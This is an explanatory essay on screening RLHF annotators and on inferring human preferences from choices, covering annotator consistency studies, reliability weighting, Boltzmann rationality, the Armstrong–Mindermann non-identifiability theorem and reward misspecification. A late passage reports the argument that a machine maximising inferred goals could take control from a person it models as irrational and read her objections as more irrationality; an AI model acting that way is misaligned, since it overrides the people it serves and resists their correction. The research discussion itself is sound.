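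Coyne recommends giving respondents different roles depending on the question. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds cheerful or formal. Questions about medication doses call for evidence about facts, and questions about offensive language call for evidence about community standards. Political controversies should go to a representative group with the authority to decide them. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. There is a correct answer to who won, but a representative group could vote to withhold it. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are put to a vote, and for now the developer does.

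### Are inconsistent annotators worse judges?

Ghafouri and colleagues propose judging annotators by whether their own answers are consistent, rather than by comparing them with other people. If someone gives conflicting scores to nearly identical items, her answers may be non-attitudes or constructed preferences, and a developer should be wary of training a model on them.

They looked for such conflicts in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a person's scores.

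| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for the same dataset and similarity cutoff, but based on 43,933 pairs. A likely explanation is that PRISM participants saw several models' replies to each opening prompt, and the larger count treats those as similar pairs because the prompt is the same. People ought to score a good reply and a bad one differently. Even among the 136 pairs in the smaller count, only 65 had identical replies, and the same model wrote both replies in only 44 of those.

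Those 44 cases are better evidence, since the same person had scored exactly the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Correct answer about whether you can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
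| Measurement artifact | 4 | Chatbot repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Chatbot agreed that no one who leads an insurrection can be good | 63 and 85 |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the question when preferences are constructed, fixing the task when it produces artifacts, and using genuine preferences for training. As with the chatbot greeting, they assigned the types mainly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight over factual answers. But someone might have scored the geocache answer 89 when it appeared beside worse replies and 15 when it appeared beside better ones.

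The PluriHarms analysis compared ratings within seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it, and these scores are hard to reconcile. In the other four pairs, the researchers decided which prompt was more harmful, but 7.9% of paired ratings scored the other prompt higher by more than 15 points. These pairs work like dominance tests and have the same weakness. For example, the researchers expected a request about winning the trust of children under 12 online to score higher than one about 14- to 16-year-olds, but an annotator might disagree because she thinks teenagers are more often online without supervision.

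### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go?

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median on a measure of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, a developer who filtered for consistency would also be choosing stricter judges, and the resulting model would probably refuse more requests.

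The measure behind this result doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers divided the variance of her ratings within the theme by the variance they would expect in a random set of her ratings of the same size:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance in a random set

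A value well below 1 means that she rated prompts on the same theme similarly. The division corrects for the simplest form of ceiling effect, in which a strict person looks consistent only because she rates nearly everything close to 100. If all her ratings lie between 90 and 100, both variances are small and the ratio is about 1.

It doesn't rule out a ceiling within the most serious themes. Suppose two annotators see the same differences between prompts, but one rates everything 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100:

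| | Serious theme | Mild theme | Inconsistency, serious theme | Inconsistency, mild theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Strict | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The strict annotator looks much more consistent than the lenient one on the serious theme, but only because the scale stops at 100. On the mild theme she looks less consistent. With one theme of each kind, her average inconsistency is only slightly lower than the lenient annotator's (0.24 against 0.27), but it would be clearly lower if most themes were serious. Most themes in a dataset about harm may well be serious, so the scale's ceiling could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, though the appendices don't test for this.

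The measure also counts careful distinctions as inconsistency. One of the seven pairs is a question about which household objects people use to injure themselves, with and without an explanation that the person asking wants to avoid the risks. In the test of wording, the researchers expected annotators to rate the version with the explanation as less harmful. But an annotator who makes such distinctions gives more varied ratings within the self-harm theme, and so gets a higher inconsistency score, than someone who rates every self-harm prompt at 90.

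The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority's verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 17 are about 11% of PluriHarms's 150 prompts. Adding the 11 gives 28, or 18.7%, which suggests that the headline figure may include labels that flipped when the consistent annotators were left out. The researchers don't show the calculation. Some labels would also flip after dropping a random half of the annotators, because people were closely divided on them, and the paper doesn't report how many.

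Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering produces better models. They found that age, education, income, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. A developer who checked only whether the remaining annotators still matched the population on such traits would therefore not notice that the filter had removed the more permissive ones.

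### Losing a vote without being removed

A developer can keep every annotator and still give some of them no influence. Statistical methods for estimating annotators' reliability go back at least to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979, and a simple version shows the problem. Suppose annotators answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each has a probability p of being right. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best way to combine the answers is a vote in which each person's weight is:

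weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A respondent who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, one who is right 70% of the time has 0.85, and one who is right half the time has 0, because her answers are no better than a coin toss.

The developer usually doesn't know the right answers, so it estimates each annotator's accuracy, p, from how often they agree with the majority. Suppose a nurse answers 50 factual questions and 50 questions about values, and agrees with the majority on all the factual questions but none of the others. Her estimated accuracy is 50/100 = 0.5, which gives her a weight of zero on every question, including the factual ones. Her answers have no effect, even though the developer hasn't formally excluded her. If she gives the right answer about a drug dose and two annotators with weights of 0.85 give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins by 1.7 to 0.

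If she had matched the majority only 40 times in 100, her weight would be −0.41. Whenever she called a reply harmful, the method would treat that as evidence that the reply was harmless.

Estimating reliability separately for each kind of question would fix the factual half. Her estimated accuracy of 98% on facts would give her a weight of 3.9 there, enough to outvote the other two. On the value questions it would make the results worse, because she never agreed with the majority and would get a large negative weight. The method assumes that every question has a right answer and that the majority usually finds it. That may be true of drug doses, but if people disagree about values because they want different things, the developer should record how many hold each view rather than estimate who is accurate.

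### What an average can hide

Even equal weights require assumptions about how annotators think. The usual way to compare two text-generating systems is to have people rate samples from each and see which has the higher average. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) show that this method captures an annotator's preference only if she maximises expected utility, which requires the independence axiom that Allais rejected. For example, a company might prefer one chatbot to another but find both unusable after learning that both occasionally produce offensive text. It would then be indifferent between them, although one would still have the higher average.

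Rounding can also reverse a preference. Suppose a reader's enjoyment of a story runs from 0 to 5, and she rounds it up to a rating of one to five stars. Every story from system X is worth 3.0 to her, so X averages three stars. Half of system Y's stories are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, so they get three and four stars and average 3.5. Y has the higher average rating, but she enjoys X's stories more on average (3.0 against 2.6).

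Ethayarajh and Jurafsky instead had annotators read samples from two systems and estimate the probability that they would prefer one to the other. They tried both methods on stories by people and by versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They expected five results, including that readers would prefer each larger version to the next smaller one. The probability method found all five and the standard method only two. This supports the new method if the expectations were right, but readers may not have liked the larger models' stories more. Asking for probabilities also makes it possible to check for contradictions, such as a 70% chance of preferring X to Y and a 60% chance of preferring Y to X. Only 29 of the 60 annotators remained after this check. But people who struggle with percentages may still know which stories they like, and some of the method's success may be due to which annotators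 remained.

Experts can also disagree with one another, which makes their judgments hard to average. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented users with mental health problems. After a 90-minute joint practice session, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The share of the variation in scores that came from differences between the replies, rather than from the raters, ranged from 9% to 30% across the qualities. The researchers count anything below 40% as poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

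The psychiatrists disagreed most over whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist, whom the paper calls C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that psychiatrist A scored 4. In interviews afterwards, C said that a reply deserved a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy. Averaging 4 and 2 gives 3, a score that neither of them would defend. Filtering raters for agreement would probably remove C, and the model would then be less likely to learn to give the reminder.

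Three people are too few to show how common such disagreements are. The poor agreement may also partly reflect the replies themselves, because if most were of similar quality, even small disagreements would account for most of the variation. The scores typically differed from their average by only about half a point. The paper also treats C's high scores for potential harm as part of a consistent, stricter outlook, but it describes the scales in conflicting ways, so it's unclear whether a 5 meant the most harm or the least. The interviews are still good evidence that C's low scores for stating limits were deliberate.

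Sometimes people disagree less than the final label suggests, because they would accept several answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt with three replies and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of the three people. On those prompts, keeping only the most popular reply would discard another that a majority also accepted. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

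Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, each reply would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted reply, close to the actual 79%. The 79% therefore mostly shows that people accept a lot of replies when they can, and isn't evidence that they shared particular views. A forced choice would still have hidden how many replies they found acceptable. It's unclear how much of that information training would lose, because a reward model can give two replies nearly equal scores, and Chua and colleagues didn't train one.

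Their own sample also shrank, from the 44 people they selected to the 20 who remained after task completion, quality filtering and record matching. They don't say how many people each step removed, so readers can't tell whether those removed had different views from those who stayed.

### The case for screening

One good reason for developers to screen annotators is that a single annotator can have a large influence on a model. Jafari and colleagues point to research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. If one careless person supplied 100 of them, a tenth of the data would be worthless, and the model might repeat those mistakes to many users.

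Mistakes about safety can also do much more harm than mistakes about style. An annotator who gives 0 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems has probably misread it. Even if she meant it, the developer has no duty to build a model that follows her view. Coyne notes that when annotators extend the designers' judgment, responsibility for the model stays with the developer. That is an advantage when something goes wrong, and this arrangement requires annotators to apply the developer's policy, including the parts they dislike.

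Developers can screen annotators by checking whether they repeat their own judgments, rather than whether they agree with others. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items, because one or two reversals could easily be chance. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend offering an "unsure" option, so that people without an opinion don't have to invent one, and reviewing anyone who fails before excluding them.

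A repeated item is a fairer test than a gold answer about values, because annotators can pass it whatever they believe. It still favours people with firm opinions over those who can see two sides of a question, and a developer that wants to represent the public needs both. The developer could find out what it loses by screening if it hired some of the rejected applicants to evaluate the finished model. OpenAI did something similar with an unscreened group, but its members had never taken the test, so their approval doesn't show what the people who failed would have thought.

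## Can a machine learn what people want without assuming how rational they are?

A machine cannot learn what people want from their behaviour alone. It also needs an assumption about how their choices relate to their goals, and if that assumption is wrong, it can infer the opposite of what they want. Survey researchers face the same problem when they decide whether an odd answer is a mistake or a preference. They can decide after seeing the answers, whereas an AI developer usually has to build the decision into a formula beforehand.

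### From choices to goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, and a machine learns by trial and error how to score highly. That works for chess, where a win can score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but it is much harder to write a score for scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead starts from records of what people did and infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour. It can then pursue that reward in situations the records don't cover. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is in Google Maps. Google used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery, and raised its measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

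Rawat and Rust show that this field and the economics of discrete choice arrived separately at much the same mathematics. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

Here U(a) is how much the person values option a, and β measures how rational she is, from random choice at 0 to near-perfect choice at high values. AI researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality. With two options, it is the logit formula again, with β in place of the scale λ. Developers use this version in RLHF to fit reward models to annotators' comparisons.

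Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The formula then fixes the product of β and the difference in value, but neither of them separately:

β × (U(A) − U(B)) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

| Assumed β | What the machine infers |
|---|---|
| 1 | A is better by 1 |
| 0.5 | A is better by 2 |
| −1 | B is better by 1 |

If the machine only has to choose for this person, it gives her A whether her β is 1 or 0.5. But if it also has to consider someone else, who prefers B by 1.5, adding up the two people's values favours B if the first person's β is 1 and A if it is 0.5.

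A negative β means that a person usually picks the option she considers worse. One possible example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, mentioned in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). Researchers normally assume that β isn't negative. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, describes Boltzmann rationality as the most common model of human feedback and requires β to be zero or greater. That assumption is sensible for most choices, but the choices themselves can't confirm it.

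### Three explanations of the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They suppose that a machine already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They then split her behaviour into a reward function, R, and a "planner", meaning whatever process turns her goals into actions, including all her biases. The machine must work out both from her behaviour.

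Consider a patient who always chooses the cream over surgery. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The cream (reward R) | Picks what she wants most |
| Anti-rational | Surgery (reward −R) | Picks what she wants least |
| Habit | Nothing in particular | Picks the cream whatever her goals |

All three predict the same choices, so watching her for longer will not help. The proof is short: for any reward function, one can imagine a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed behaviour, so the behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

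Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are mostly harmless. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even a machine with the right model of choice can recover the reward function only up to a certain kind of adjustment, roughly that of adding points for arriving somewhere and taking them away on leaving. This changes the scores but not which plans are better, whereas swapping R for −R turns the best plan into the worst.

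This ambiguity would hardly matter in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, observes that if two theories make identical predictions, we can use either. But a machine that is supposed to help the patient has to do more than predict her behavior. It will give her the cream if it accepts the rational explanation and book her in for surgery if it accepts the anti-rational one.

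Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the anti-rational one, even though it may seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, since a program that picks the lowest score is no longer than one that picks the highest. The habit explanation is also very simple, because a program that describes the patient's behaviour needs only a few more lines to represent her as having no goals and just behaving that way.

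An accurate explanation of a real person would probably be longer than any of these, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need those details, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

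This last step is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. Their result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. But the problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If someone's real goals and the exact opposite goals take about the same number of lines to describe, simplicity gives little reason to choose between them.

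People still manage to work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal and a reasonable way of pursuing it. They call these normative assumptions, and a machine would need some too.

### Building a known bias into the model

One option is to tell the machine which mistakes people make. Evans and his colleagues modelled people who give in to temptation, using a formula in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the same person would rather wait the extra day for the $110.

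In their main example, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had foreseen the temptation, she might have taken a longer route. Over three trips, she goes to the donut shop twice and the café once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers donuts. Their model, which includes temptation, gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and a higher one if its prior treats large random errors as unlikely.

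They also asked 120 people to rate explanations for routes like these, and the highest-rated explanations were giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Participants had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café, which weakens this support.

The method assumes that the true bias is on the researcher's list. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who underestimates how long a paper will take. He starts a month early, expecting to need two weeks, but is still working through the night when he misses the deadline. If the list includes only temptation, a machine might infer that he enjoys writing all night and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

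It also assumes that the woman's real preference is the café, which she wants from a distance, and that wanting a donut up close is a bias. Most dieters would probably agree. But like the worker choosing next week's snack while hungry, she may know better what she wants when the food is in front of her, and her route doesn't show which preference to trust.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could discover people's biases for itself. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small mazes, some squares of which were worth points. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and half made random errors as well. A neural network learned how they turned goals into actions, and the researchers then measured how many points a machine could earn by pursuing the goals it had inferred for them:

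| What the method assumed | Average share of possible points |
|---|---|
| People choose optimally | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann rational | 79.7% |
| People's goals are known for some mazes | 89.5% |
| People are close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Neither known goals nor near-optimal choice | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. That version predicted people's behavior best. For people who chose optimally, it predicted 72% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started by assuming near-optimal choice. But the goals it inferred were almost useless. It got exactly the same score for all 12 kinds of people, which suggests that the inferred goals had little to do with what anyone did.

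So learning people's biases worked only with an assumption that the methods couldn't learn from the data. Assuming that some of a person's goals are known in advance is reasonable in a maze, where researchers can tell people what to aim for. It is less helpful for a patient deciding about a scar, because her goals are what the researcher wants to find out. Both successful methods also assumed that people make the same sort of mistakes in every maze, but someone who is careful with money may be careless with their health.

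The study used only simulated people, and the neural network was an imperfect substitute for exact calculation. An exact method that assumed optimal choice earned at least 96% of the points for five of the six kinds of people who made no random errors. But it earned 9% for people whose only fault was random error, which lowered its average to 72%, below the averages of both successful learning methods.

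### Which choices reveal the most?

Mistakes can be informative if the machine models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who could walk past a dangerous hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better. A machine that models her as an optimist therefore learns more from her than from the rational person, but one that models her as rational will be misled.

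Difficult decisions can also reveal more than easy ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above some threshold. If her threshold is 20%, she must consider a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If all her patients have a 1% or a 99% chance of disease, her decisions are compatible with almost any threshold. If she treats a patient with a 25% chance and sends home one with a 15% chance, her threshold is between the two, so she must consider a missed case between 3 and 5.7 times as bad.

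The paper shows that a machine can sometimes identify this ratio exactly even if the doctor doesn't decide optimally. This is encouraging, but the case is narrow, with two possible decisions and two possible mistakes. It also requires some assumption connecting her decisions to her goals, because the theorem applies to doctors too. A doctor who wanted her patients to stay ill could use the same threshold in reverse.

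It is harder to infer the preferences of people who are still working out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until, on average, they are almost as good as the best available. A machine can infer which option she prefers in each situation, but generally not how she ranks the others. It can learn more if she is Boltzmann rational, but for that she would have to know exactly how good every option is, and someone who is still learning does not. Survey respondents who have never thought about screening tests are in much the same position.

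### Asking people when they have made a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest building on the fact that people often agree about who is being irrational. Almost everyone would accept that the taste of a chocolate should affect what one pays for it and that one's social security number shouldn't. Opinions will differ on whether a shopkeeper's rudeness should lower what one pays, since the chocolate is the same but people may reasonably object to rewarding rudeness. A machine could ask people which influences they think should matter, and treat only the rest as bias.

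This seems the most promising approach, because it lets the person decide what counts as a mistake. It assumes that her opinion about her own reasoning is more reliable than the choice it corrects. That is often true, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such opinions vary with culture, the individual, and even the order of the questions. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people were as willing to change their choices to fit a senseless rule as to fit a standard axiom. A machine that asked leading questions could get people to make whatever correction it suggested. It would do better to ask each question in several ways and treat an answer that keeps changing as a weak preference.

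How someone reached a decision can also be a clue to what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. If she was thinking about her cards, she expected to win and wants the money. If she was thinking about Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and wanted to, perhaps because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him. The call fits both of these opposite goals. Knowing her thoughts would show which goal she had, and people who think aloud during surveys provide a rough version of theirs. But a machine that examined her brain would still need a way to identify which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

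Developers could also try to make people fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that teaching people about a particular model of preference moved their stated preferences towards it. This makes the reward function easier to infer. But as with the warning in the heart-failure survey, it isn't clear whether the teaching helps people say what they want or leads them to answer a different question.

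### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

All these methods use a simplified model of how people choose, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a small bias designed to do damage can make the inferred goals wrong by any amount. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the goals grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Under those conditions, a more accurate model of how people choose would reliably lead to better inferences.

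Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and Bhatia rely on a mathematical condition that may not hold in practice, and that Hong and Bhatia's measure of error can be small even when two reward functions rank every plan in opposite orders. Using a measure based on how reward functions rank plans, Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals.

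An example with survey answers shows how this can happen. Suppose a patient's β is 1, but she also ticks the wrong box 1% of the time, which the machine's model leaves out. She answers many questions about avoiding a complication and about two separate benefits:

| | True value | How often she chooses it | Value the machine infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the complication | 10 | 99.0% | 4.6 |
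| First benefit | 3 | 94.4% | 2.8 |
| Second benefit | 3 | 94.4% | 2.8 |

She would not accept the complication in return for both benefits, since 10 is more than 6. The machine would accept it for her, since 4.6 is less than 5.6. A one-in-a-hundred slip reverses the decision because, under the formula, even a 1% error rate implies a fairly weak preference.

The machine can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she couldn't properly judge the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared them will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst for her true goals among the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot infers the opposite goals because it assumes she chose well. The paper finds that some errors of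 this kind do less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure what the options were could choose the assumption whose errors would be less harmful.

Checking whether the model fits may not reveal the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any pattern of behaviour looks noisily rational under some reward function, as long as the person chooses each option some of the time. The model can therefore fit her behaviour even if that reward function is not her own.

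### Adjusting rationality one answer at a time

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, drop the assumption that β is the same for every answer. A language model estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias produced the annotator's choice, and a formula converts this into a β between 0 and 1:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how likely bias must be before an answer loses much of its influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, an answer with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

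This can overturn a large majority. Suppose three quarters of annotators prefer answer X and the rest prefer Y. With a β of 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward model scores X higher by 1.1. If the language model estimates an 80% chance of bias for every vote for X and a 20% chance for every vote for Y, the best-fitting reward model scores Y higher by 2.5.

Sometimes that is the right result. In a famous experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true. Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions about errors like this and made the wrong answer the preferred one three times out of four. On the larger set, a model gave the right answer 42% of the time before training, about 2% after training with a fixed β, and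 68% after training with an adjustable β. Changing β for everyone at once made no difference, presumably because it reduced the influence of right and wrong answers equally.

The method's success depended on knowing the right answers. The researchers simulated the biased annotators instead of recruiting them, and they chose θ and k to favour answers known to be correct. They also used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find where the language model's verdicts were systematically backwards, and reversed those verdicts. The method improved results by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the language model recognised well, and by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing.

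Preferences usually have no known correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, but it is weak for the Allais gambles, because people still disagree about whether the pattern found in decades of experiments is a mistake. The method also judges annotators by the answers they pick, so someone who picks the expected answer without reading the question keeps her full influence, while someone who picks the other after careful thought may lose nearly all of hers.

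### What would people want if they knew more?

Some proposals are based on what people would choose in better conditions rather than what they choose now. The best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

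The idea is appealing in simple cases. If a patient chooses the cream because she thinks it clears more cancers than surgery, when it actually clears fewer, a doctor who wants to help her will respond to what she is trying to achieve. But the idea is preference purification applied to all of humanity, and it faces the same objections. What a person would want after learning more may also depend on which arguments she heard first.

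Extrapolation doesn't avoid the theorem either. To predict what the patient would want after more thought, the machine must distinguish the goals in her present thinking from the errors. If it treats her dislike of scars as an error, it will predict that she wouldn't mind them after more thought.

A mistake of this sort could be hard to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine that maximises someone's inferred goals has an incentive to take control from her if it models her as irrational, since it could then pursue those goals better than she does. If the inferred goals are wrong, it will treat her objections as further evidence that she is irrational.

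Seth Baum raises a different problem in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Even if designers try to avoid imposing their own ethics by having an AI follow the views of society as a whole, someone must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum argues that these are ethical decisions. Children, future generations and animals could count or not. The AI could measure what people say now or what they would say after reflection. It could count votes or add up the strength of people's preferences, and these methods can favour different sides.

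Yudkowsky would answer that the designers choose only a starting point, which the extrapolated public could revise. That helps if every reasonable starting point leads to the same result. Otherwise, the designers' choice decides the outcome, and a group they exclude at the start may have no say in whether it is included later. Rawls had to describe his competent judges before he could consult them, and an AI developer also has to specify whose judgments count before consulting anyone.

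### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. A preference records that a woman ranks a cream above surgery but not why, and her reasons may matter more than the ranking. Some of her values may have no common measure, so no single number can represent them all. They also deny that rational people must maximise expected utility, and note that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, since a man who wants to hurt his neighbour can have consistent preferences.

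"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, instead of human preferences, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. A medical assistant, for example, might have a duty to describe the treatment options accurately, answer questions and leave the decision to the patient. It could do most of this without estimating β, the parameter for how rational the patient's choices are.

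A defender of preferences can accept much of the criticism. Preferences can be incomplete, and a model can represent values with no common measure by leaving some options unranked. Respondents can have preferences about reasons and rules as well as treatments. The people who negotiate the standards will also bring their own preferences, so someone must still answer Baum's questions about who takes part, how to find out what they think, and what to do if they disagree.

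Standards for a role seem better where the machine can leave the choice to the person, because it then needs to guess much less about what she wants. But a medical assistant still needs a rule for a patient who asks for something that looks like a terrible mistake. To follow it, the assistant must judge whether she has misunderstood her options or understands them and wants something unusual.
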